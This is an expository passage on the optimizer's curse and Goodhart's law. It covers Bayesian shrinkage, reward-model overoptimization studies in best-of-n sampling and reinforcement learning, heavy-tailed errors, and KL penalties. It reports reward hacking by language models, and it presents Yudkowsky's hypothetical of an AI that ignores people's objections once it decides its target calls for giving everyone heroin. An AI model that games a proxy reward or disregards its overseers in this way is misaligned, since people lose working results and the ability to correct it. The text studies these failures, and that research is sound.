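| 1,000 | 14.0 | over 99% | 1.0 |

The winner nearly always takes the book when there is one widget, but almost never when there are a thousand, because at least one widget is then almost sure to get a higher estimate than the book. Unlike the manager's extra projects, the extra widgets add chances for a large error without adding any better prizes.

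Karnofsky worried that if all donors followed their highest raw estimates, nearly all donations would go to the people they knew least about. Donors know less about distant strangers than about their own communities, so their estimates of how much good they can do for strangers are noisier. Helping strangers may still do more good, but a higher estimate is weak evidence of this when it is also much noisier.

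The raffle winner can avoid the problem without ignoring most of the widgets. Suppose the winner doesn't know that all widgets are alike and uses the same prior for every prize, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 3. If the book's estimate is 10, its posterior mean is 9.1. A widget with an estimate of 14 has a posterior mean of 5.7 and would need an estimate of 23.5 to match the book. Even with a thousand widgets, a winner who ranks the prizes by posterior mean chooses a widget only about one time in a thousand.

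### Choosing when the prior is itself an estimate

The winner's prior was a guess, and when the noise is unequal, a poor guess can change the choice. With many options, the chooser can instead estimate the prior from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. Coey and Hung, who work at Meta, studied how much a chooser loses by doing this, compared with an ideal chooser who knows the true prior and selects the options with the highest posterior means. In their model, the chooser knows how noisy each estimate is and must select a fixed fraction of the options, such as a tenth, aiming for the highest average true value.

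They proved that the loss shrinks with the square of the error in the estimated prior. If the prior belongs to a known family, such as the normal distributions, that error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Quadrupling the number of options then halves the error and cuts the loss to a quarter.

The loss from a small error in the prior is the number of wrong selections times the average loss from each, and both are small. The error changes the selection only for options close to the cutoff, and a smaller error affects fewer of them. Each wrong selection loses little value because it replaces an option just above the cutoff with one just below it. Selecting good options is therefore easier than estimating their exact value.

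In one of Coey and Hung's examples, the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the options and 2 for the other half. If the estimated prior mean is too high, the posterior means rise by 50 percent of the excess for the precise options and 80 percent for the noisy ones. This favors the noisy options, and some of them displace better ones near the cutoff.

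Coey and Hung tested the method on 4,677 experiments from the website Upworthy, each comparing the click rates of two versions of an article's headline and image. They used these data to estimate a realistic prior, treated it as the truth, and simulated new experiments in which the chooser had to pick the best 10 percent. With a thousand experiments and a suitable family of priors, the loss could be as small as one ten-thousandth of the noise in a typical estimate.

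A normal prior did worse than a family that fitted the data, because its tails were too thin. The resulting loss did not approach zero as the number of experiments grew, though it was still smaller than the loss from ranking by raw estimates. A completely flexible prior eventually did well, but with fewer experiments it caused a larger loss than the simpler family that fitted the data.

The theorem applies to selecting a fixed fraction of a growing list, so it doesn't guarantee the same small loss when choosing only the top option out of thousands. It also assumes that the noise in an estimate is unrelated to the option's true value. If the noisiest options are also the worst, as in the raffle, using one prior for every option leaves out useful information.

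### A test for extreme estimates

An extreme estimate counts against an option only if it is a sign of greater error or of a worse prior. One can check by imagining a lower estimate, with everything else known about the option and its evaluation unchanged. If the option would then look less attractive, the high estimate counts in its favor, however much one discounts it.

The manager's leading project passes this test, because lowering its estimate from $18 million to $15 million would lower its posterior mean from $14 million to $12.5 million. The mosquito-net calculation fails. A cost of $0.0001 per life saved is better evidence of an arithmetic error than of an extraordinarily effective charity, so a less extreme result would be more encouraging.

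The best option can depend on what the chooser knows. In the raffle with ten widgets, a winner who can see which prizes are widgets should prefer a widget with an estimate of 14 to one with an estimate of 10. If the prizes are wrapped and the winner sees only the estimates, the winner should prefer a prize with an estimate of 10, which is probably the book and is worth 8.5 on average. A prize with an estimate of 14 is worth only 1.2 on average because it is almost certainly a widget. The book would hardly ever get an estimate so far from its true value.

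## Regressional Goodhart and learned reward models

The manager's analysts estimate each project's true value directly. Often nobody can do that, so people optimize a measurable proxy instead. A school may use test scores as a proxy for learning, and a language model developer may use a reward model's score as one for the quality of an answer.

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control an outcome. Goodhart's law is now better known in a looser form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that people use the law for several different failures. Expanding on an earlier list by Garrabrant (2017), they distinguish four:

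- Regressional: a high proxy score is partly due to error, so selecting for the score also selects for error.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the true value over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its readings stop predicting the damage.
- Causal: someone acts on the relationship between proxy and true value, and the action changes it. A developer who picks a site for its wind speed and fills it with windmills can slow the wind there.
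- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure in a way that defeats its purpose. In a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal failures can come from selection alone. A causal failure also needs an intervention, and an adversarial one needs another party with different goals.

In the simplest regressional model, the proxy x is the true value μ plus an independent normal error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider accepting every option whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the manager funded every project with an estimate of at least $18 million, then under the usual prior and error spread, the accepted projects would have an average estimate of $20.6 million but an average true value of $15.3 million. This is the optimizer's curse with a threshold in place of a single winner.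 On average, the accepted projects are still worth much more than the typical proposal.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law in *Goodhart's Curse*. The term means that a powerful system optimizing a proxy for what people value will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high, even if the proxy is right on average.

Yudkowsky's idea extends the optimizer's curse in two ways. The first concerns the size of the search. A system that improves its plans step by step never lists its options, but it still selects from an enormous number of them. A more capable system searches more widely, so it can find smaller and rarer flaws in the proxy.

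The second concerns the kind of error. The manager's analysts know what they are trying to estimate, and more study would shrink their errors. Yudkowsky adds errors in the definition of the target itself, which remain even when better information removes the error in the estimate. Suppose designers tell an AI system to give people whatever human brains most want. At first the system is unsure what that is, so it treats people's objections as evidence. Later it learns enough about brains to conclude that the target, as defined, calls for giving everyone heroin. It then learns nothing new from objections, so it ignores them.

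*Goodhart's Curse* also concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out when the curse applies. If the proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy is still the best strategy and will probably give a very high true value. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people as happy as possible would produce more smiles than usual, but the system could get vastly more by filling the world with microscopic smiley faces, which would produce no happiness.

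### Why the tails come apart

Even in the harmless normal case, the option with the highest proxy score is usually not the best one. Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional Goodhart is also called "tails come apart", because the rankings by proxy score and true value agree less toward the top. The table shows this for the manager as the number of proposals grows, with the same prior and error spread as before.

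| Number of projects | Average highest estimate | Average true value of that project | Average true value of the best project | Chance that they are the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $18.7 million | $14.4 million | $16.2 million | 42% |
| 100 | $24.2 million | $17.1 million | $20.0 million | 22% |
| 1,000 | $28.3 million | $19.2 million | $23.0 million | 12% |

The best of a thousand projects has an exceptional true value but usually an ordinary estimation error. Many other projects are nearly as good, and one of them is likely to have a large positive error that lifts its estimate above the best project's. Adding more projects adds more of these near-equals, so the chance of picking the best one falls.

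The chosen project is nonetheless very good. With a thousand proposals, its average true value is 2.3 prior spreads above the mean, a level that only about 1 percent of projects exceed. Its advantage over the prior mean is about 71 percent of the best project's, however many projects there are. The estimates therefore remain useful at the extremes, and each increase in the number of proposals leads to a better choice, even though the top estimate rarely identifies the best project.

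### What independent normal error predicts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state the regressional effect as a formula and use it to interpret an experiment. The formula is the shrinkage rule with an allowance for a proxy that is too high or too low on average. Let b be that average error. Subtracting b from the proxy score leaves an unbiased estimate, so if true values and errors are independent and normal, the earlier shrinkage formula, with the same k, applies to x − b:

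average true value at proxy score x = m + k(x − m − b)

Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the errors are not normally distributed, provided the errors stay within narrow limits and the true values are normally distributed.

Since k lies between 0 and 1, each extra point of proxy score adds some true value on average, but less than a point. If this were the only problem with a proxy, stronger selection would widen the gap between proxy score and true value but would never lower true value on average. A measured fall in true quality under stronger selection would therefore show that the errors are not independent and normal, or that another kind of Goodhart failure is occurring.

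### The gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a fall in language models. Measuring true quality with human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

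Gao and colleagues then selected for high proxy scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers with a language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write answers with higher proxy scores. In both cases they tracked the gold score as the selection became stronger.

To measure the strength of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the selected answers with those of the original language model. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. It is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to its square root, d. With the original model's average gold score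 set to zero, the curves were:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

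In best-of-n sampling, the gold score declines slowly after its peak as the number of answers n increases, because d grows slowly with n. If the score peaked at n = 1,000 and the formula held indefinitely, it would fall back to its starting level only at about 50 billion answers.

The curves average many questions, and single questions follow them much less closely. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had the highest proxy and gold scores of the three, 0.95 and 0.55.

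Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores and a weaker decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than the other method to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

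### Reading the two terms of the curve

Gao and colleagues interpreted the α term as the part of the curve that regressional Goodhart can explain. The normal model makes this plausible. For n between 10 and 1,000, the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.3 times d. If proxy scores were normal, the selected answer's proxy score would therefore rise almost linearly with d. With independent normal errors, its gold score would rise by k times that amount, also almost linearly but with a gentler slope. Gao and colleagues treated the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

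The β term bends the gold curve downward, which independent normal error cannot do. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes this bend mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. Selection then favors answers unlike any in the training data. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller β because they remain accurate over a wider range of answers.

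The fall shows that independent normal error cannot be the whole explanation, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what else is involved. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, so the difference in slopes is only approximate. They also acknowledge that causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional kind in their data. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, the proxy may reward length itself, and selection will then produce longer answers that are no better. Some errors may also be heavy-tailed rather than normal, which means they are occasionally enormous. Such errors could also produce a decline, and the curves do not show whether the cause is heavy-tailed error or a proxy that fails on unfamiliar answers.

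### How often true quality falls

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so stronger selection can only improve the true reward.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common the decline is in small artificial environments such as grids and branching trees. In each environment they generated a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 combinations of settings. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often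 the same thing happens with language models.

The 2025 study by Khalaf and colleagues was closer to Gao's experiment. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and treated the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, either all correctly labeled or with a quarter mislabeled. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, more markedly with mislabeled or fewer comparisons. In others it fell from the start. In a few runs it stayed flat or declined over small and medium values of n, then suddenly improved.

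Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem about best-of-n sampling. According to the theorem, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, its average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is

u − 1.16u¹⁰ + 0.64u¹⁰⁰

Quality then rises to about the 76th percentile, falls to about the 98th and partly recovers at the top. For the best of n answers, a term u^j averages n/(n + j). Average quality is therefore 0.40 for a single answer, 0.50 for the best of 3, 0.23 for the best of 50 and 0.43 for the best of 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Unless that condition is met, true quality that has started to fall may rise again.

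### How high the peak is

A proxy's training data limit how much anyone can gain by selecting with it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured this limit with much larger models than Gao and colleagues had used. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had it choose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192. They recorded the gold score at the best value of n.

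The peak rose roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, this formula fitted almost no better than log M without the square root, explaining 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks compared with 99.0 percent. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted significantly better. A formula in which the peak grew in proportion to M did much worse, at 57.1 percent.

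Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a model very like the manager's problem, in which someone chooses among options with normally distributed true values, using a limited number of comparisons between them. They prove that the average gain over an uninformed choice is at most

τ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller quantity, stronger selection raises the limit. Once log(1 + 2pM) is smaller, only more data can raise it. The formula gives the most that anyone could gain, so it does not predict whether a particular proxy's true quality will level off or fall after that point.

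### Problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and reasoning problems allow a more direct test because researchers can check whether the selected answer is correct without a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to select one. The table compares the highest accuracy at any number of answers with the accuracy with 512 answers.

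| Problem set | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard to problems much harder than those in the reward model's training data, which would make it an extremal failure. In one GSM8K example, the reward model gave the highest of its 1,000 scores to a long, step-by-step answer that was wrong. Two newer but small reward models also showed a rise and fall on GSM8K.

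Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found more encouraging average results with higher-ranked reward models and many more answers. Their data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The table shows how often a reward model with 8 billion parameters selected a correct answer. The last column includes only the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, meaning that accuracy improved at first and later declined.

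| Number of answers | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy in cases of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 14.2% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers, and it also rose over this range with the three other reward models in the comparison. The fall in the last column is steep partly because those problems were selected for their falling accuracy. When 8,192 of only 10,000 answers are considered, the result for each problem also depends heavily on whether its few highest-scoring answers happen to be right. The column therefore shows that a rising average can hide large declines on some problems, but not how common those declines are.

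Yano and colleagues show that these declines can occur with ordinary score distributions. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. The highest of n normal scores is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. With only a few answers, a correct one will usually score highest. At about 90 answers of each type, √(2 log n) is 3, so the best correct answer and the best wrong answer both score about 9. As the number of answers grows further, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be wrong.

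The scores within each group are normally distributed here, but the errors are not independent of true quality, because the reward model's scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Yano and colleagues tabulated scores for 18 combinations of reward model, language model and problem set. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger spread in 16.

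## Heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on true value

Wrong answers can outscore right ones when the wrong answers' scores vary more. But a very high estimate can imply a lower expected true value than a moderately high one even when every option has the same prior and the same error distribution, as the earlier example of occasional blunders showed.

### Blunders among ordinary errors

Suppose blunders affect 1 percent of estimates instead of 5. As before, true values have a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the error spread is 1 without a blunder and 100 with one. The chooser can't tell which estimates contain blunders.

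If the chooser knew that an estimate x contained only an ordinary error, the posterior mean would be x/2. For a known blunder, it would be x/10,001, close to zero unless x is huge. The actual posterior mean is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of error is, given x. Estimates with ordinary errors have a spread of only 1.41 and almost never reach 8, so an estimate of 8 is more than a thousand times as likely to contain a blunder as not.

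| Estimate | Chance of a blunder | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 54% | 1.4 |
| 7 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.004 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.0 |

An option estimated at 3 is therefore a much better choice than one estimated at 8. In the manager's terms, a blunder would have an error spread of $400 million. A project estimated at $22 million would then have a posterior mean of $16 million, while one estimated at $42 million would have a posterior mean barely above $10 million, about the same as a proposal that nobody had analyzed.

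The posterior mean slowly rises again at enormous estimates because these errors are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. An error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. The blunders here are normal errors with a larger spread, so they are still light-tailed. The rise doesn't matter in practice, because an estimate would have to reach about 23,000 to give as high a posterior mean as an estimate of 5.

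Ignoring the blunders does more harm as the number of options grows. The table compares choosing the option with the highest estimate to choosing the one with the highest posterior mean.

| Number of options | Average true value when choosing the highest estimate | Average true value when choosing the highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 40 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 1.75 |
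| 1,000 | 0.03 | 2.18 |

Ten options usually include no blunder, so the two rules nearly always agree. A thousand options include about ten blunders, and roughly half of those raise the estimate, so the highest estimate almost certainly contains a blunder. The second chooser has the same estimates but distrusts those above about 6, and continues to do better as the list grows.

The errors need not fall into two distinct kinds. Suppose each error is normal, but its spread varies across options, following an exponential distribution with an average of 3.3. If the chooser knew each spread, this would be the familiar case of unequal noise. Without that knowledge, a high estimate is evidence that the option's error spread is large. With the same prior as before, the posterior mean peaks at about 0.6 near an estimate of 2, then falls to 0.34 at 5 and 0.24 at 10. Because these errors are heavy-tailed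 in the strict sense, the posterior mean keeps falling toward zero as the estimate rises.

Errors from several sources can make the posterior mean change direction more than once as the estimate increases. Suppose one estimate in ten counts some benefit twice, which adds 10 to it, and all estimates have normal errors with a spread of 1. The posterior mean is then 1.5 at an estimate of 3, −1.5 at 7, 0 at 10 and 1.5 at 13. It is negative at 7 because an estimate of 7 most likely belongs to a below-average option that received the extra 10.

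### Why extreme observations lose their influence

Statisticians knew this effect as a way of dealing with outliers. In 1961 Bruno de Finetti described how a Bayesian would give less and less weight to an observation the further it lay from the others. In 1973 Philip Dawid gave conditions under which the posterior mean returns to the prior mean as an observation grows. Anthony O'Hagan generalized the result in 1979 and introduced the term "outlier-proneness", according to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013).

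An estimate x favors a true value of μ over a true value of 0 by the ratio f(x − μ)/f(x), where f is the density of the errors. With normal errors, this ratio grows without limit as x increases, for any positive μ, so higher estimates keep raising the posterior mean.

If the density of the errors falls exponentially, the likelihood ratio between any two values of μ settles at a fixed number as the estimate rises. Beyond some point, a higher estimate carries no further information about μ, and the posterior mean levels off. For example, the posterior mean levels off at about 1.41 when the prior is normal with mean 0, the errors follow a Laplace distribution (whose density falls exponentially on both sides), and both have a standard deviation of 1.

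With heavy-tailed errors, the ratio of the likelihoods of two true values typically approaches 1 as the estimate grows. An error of 1,000 is almost as likely as an error of 998, so an estimate of 1,000 hardly distinguishes a true value of 0 from a true value of 2, and the posterior returns to the prior. For Cauchy errors, whose density falls in proportion to the inverse square of the error, the posterior mean is roughly 2/x for a large estimate x, or 0.2 at an estimate of 10 and 0.02 at 100.

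This reasoning requires the true values to have thinner tails than the errors, because otherwise a huge estimate could reflect a huge true value. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) proves versions of the result for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors.

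The effect is useful to a statistician with several measurements of one quantity, because the model discards a wild measurement and relies on the others. If a chooser has only one estimate per option and that estimate is absurdly high, the chooser is left knowing about as much as if nobody had measured the option. That is a reason to measure it again before rejecting it. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed the theory of heavy-tailed models in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and concluded that it did not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine practical use.

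### What strong selection gains

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, partly answered Yudkowsky's open question of when Goodhart's curse applies, for errors that are independent of the true value. They asked what happens to the average true value of all options with estimates above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. They gave the proofs in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023).

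Their first theorem has three conditions besides independence:

- The true values have a finite mean.
- The errors are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- True values above t become rarer than errors above t by more than a factor of t. More exactly, the ratio of their probabilities, multiplied by some power of t greater than 1, tends to zero.

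If these conditions hold, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options when selection is very strong, so selecting does no better than picking at random. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart.

To see where the factor of t comes from, suppose errors above t are t times as common as true values above t. At a threshold of t, roughly one in t selected options then has a true value of at least t. These options add a fixed amount to the average true value, however high the threshold, so selection keeps some of its gain. The gain disappears only if such true values are even rarer.

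The second theorem requires light-tailed errors. As t grows, the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of one above t, must tend to zero, which makes the tail lighter than exponential. The true values must also have a finite mean but no upper limit. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. Normal errors are light-tailed in this sense, so the theorem extends the earlier result that each extra point of a proxy score adds k points of true value.

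The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high estimate. Suppose the true value and the error both have standard normal distributions and add up to an estimate of 10. An even split, with 5 from each, is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 from one and nothing from the other. A very high estimate therefore implies a high true value as well as a large error.

Now suppose the true value and the error both have heavy-tailed densities proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴). An estimate of 10 is then about 39 times as likely to come entirely from one of them as to be split evenly between them. A high estimate usually comes from a large true value or a large error, rarely both. If large errors are sufficiently more common than large true values, nearly every option above a high threshold is there because of its error, whereas the highest estimates are excellent guides if large true values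 are sufficiently more common. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a danger only if their tails are heavy relative to those of the true values, which may also be heavy-tailed for things like inventions.

*How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) introduces the subject through a researcher who has run two thousand unbiased but noisy trials of charitable interventions. Thomas and Kwa credit the essay with describing the same pattern, in which a little selection improves the expected outcome but more selection undoes the improvement.

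*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases in which the true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection raises the average true value to a plateau and then has no further effect. If the errors average 0.1, the plateau is about 0.90.

When errors follow a power law, the average true value of the selected options rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls back to 0.5, the value for a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted a case in which the proxy and the true value had a correlation above 0.99 across all options, yet extreme selection did no better than a random pick. The correlation across all options mostly reflects ordinary ones, so it is a poor guide to the few at the very top.

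They also ran computer calculations with log-normal errors, where the average true value rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They could not prove this pattern and warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so by Thomas and Kwa's first theorem the average true value must eventually return to the overall average after any second rise.

Based on these cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting too small a fraction of the options can be counterproductive. Under their rough rule, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent would be risky at a correlation of 0.99. The rule is too strict for many cases, including normal errors, for which stronger selection always helps. In one of their examples, where true values also followed a power law, the decline began only at around the top one in four million.

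### Why independent error cannot make selection worse than random

Under either theorem, the selected options are no worse than average. An option with true value μ passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − μ, so a better option needs a smaller error to pass. If errors are independent of true values, every option draws its error from the same distribution, and better options pass at least as often as worse ones, whatever the shape of that distribution. The same argument applies to choosing the highest estimate from a list, because raising an option's true value cannot lower its chance of coming first.

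The argument applies to all the options above a threshold as a group, not to those with one particular estimate. When some analysts count a benefit twice, an option with an estimate of exactly 7 is worse than a random one. But the options above 7 include many good ones with estimates of 11 or 12, and the group as a whole is at least as good as average.

Thomas and Kwa were considering proposals to have AI systems write plans for AI safety research and keep the plans that people rate highest. If errors in the ratings are heavy-tailed and the plans' true quality is not, strong selection for high ratings could fail to improve quality at all. But they doubted that the errors would be independent of quality. Ambitious plans vary more in their effects and are harder to evaluate, although some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is unusually easy to check.

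### Errors that depend on the true value

When errors depend on true values, selecting options with high estimates can be useless even if the estimates are light-tailed and conditionally unbiased. Suppose half the options are worth exactly 0, and their estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other half have normally distributed true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their estimates are exact. The average true value of the options with estimates above 1 is 0.52. It falls to 0.07 for estimates above 3 and 0.0002 for estimates above 5. Nearly all the options above a high threshold are worthless because their errors vary more than the other options' true values.

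Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a similar example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. True values have a standard normal distribution, and estimates are exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, whose errors have a spread of 2. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options tends to 1, not to 0 as they state. Almost all very high estimates come from options with true values between −1 and 1, but among these, the options near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Selection therefore still raises the average true value, but only up to a limit, which would not exist if errors of the same kind were independent of true value.

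Picking the highest estimate can also do worse than picking at random. Suppose half the options are worth 1 and have exact estimates, while the other half are worth −1 and have errors of +10 or −10 with equal probability. Every estimate is unbiased given the option's true value, yet the highest estimates all belong to the bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average true value of the selected options can fall toward minus infinity as the selection threshold rises. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options.

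Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two specific kinds of dependence. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal with covariance c. For a high threshold t, the average true value of the selected options is then approximately

t × (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c)

With no covariance, the fraction is k, the usual shrinkage factor. If τ is 2 and σ is 1, the fraction is 0.8 with no correlation, 0.71 with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.0 with a correlation of −0.5. This kind of dependence changes how much the expected true value rises with each extra point of the estimate, but it still rises.

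Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors do, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. It can be negative if the errors vary more and have a strong enough negative correlation with the true values. In that case better options have lower estimates on average, so choosing options with high estimates does harm.

In the second case, the true value has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst options. The average true value of the selected options then falls toward zero, the lowest possible value, as the selection threshold rises. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. With a threshold of 10 times the smallest possible error, the average is about 0.01 if the density of the errors falls as 1/x³, and about 0.001 if it falls as 1/x⁴. Errors that large are rarer with the lighter tail,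 so only an even worse option is likely to have one. But the estimates in this example are not conditionally unbiased, since poor options are overrated on average. The example therefore shows only that the shape of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome, not that light tails are dangerous.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, questioned whether random error is the right model. In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kosoy argued that proxies usually worry people because they behave differently in different domains. Like Yudkowsky, Kosoy used the example of smiles, which would no longer indicate happiness in a world with far more lifelike replicas than humans. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may misjudge one written to manipulate its readers. Kosoy did not expect such failures to behave like independent noise.

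The theorems still hold, but this objection limits where they apply. The smiling replicas are a region of possibilities in which the proxy is always wrong for the same reason, and we can't learn anything about that region from how errors are distributed among ordinary options.

Some accounts of proxy failure involve no random error. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth considers a proxy that measures only some of the things that matter. Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which every good thing uses up limited resources. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those things could raise the proxy instead.

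In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best possible world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each (a total of 6), but slightly better than starting with 2 of each (a total of 4).

Whether maximizing the proxy does harm therefore depends on what the world was like before. Neth's Actual Balance condition is that some good that the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every achievable world in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. The condition seems plausible for a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance, since no number of trivial papers would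 make up for having no significant ones. But the result covers only the end point, not how much optimization it takes to do harm.

In Neth's example, the proxy differs from true value only by the missing beauty, and the optimizer creates most of this difference by diverting resources away from beauty. Measuring happiness more precisely would not help.

### Penalties for moving away from a base model

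Developers who train a language model to score well with a reward model usually add a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence between the two models, the measure of difference that Gao and colleagues used to track the strength of selection. Developers hope that staying close to the base model will keep training from exploiting the reward model's worst errors.

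Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. For any target average score, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some model reaches the target without exceeding the limit. It does this by very occasionally giving answers with enormous scores.

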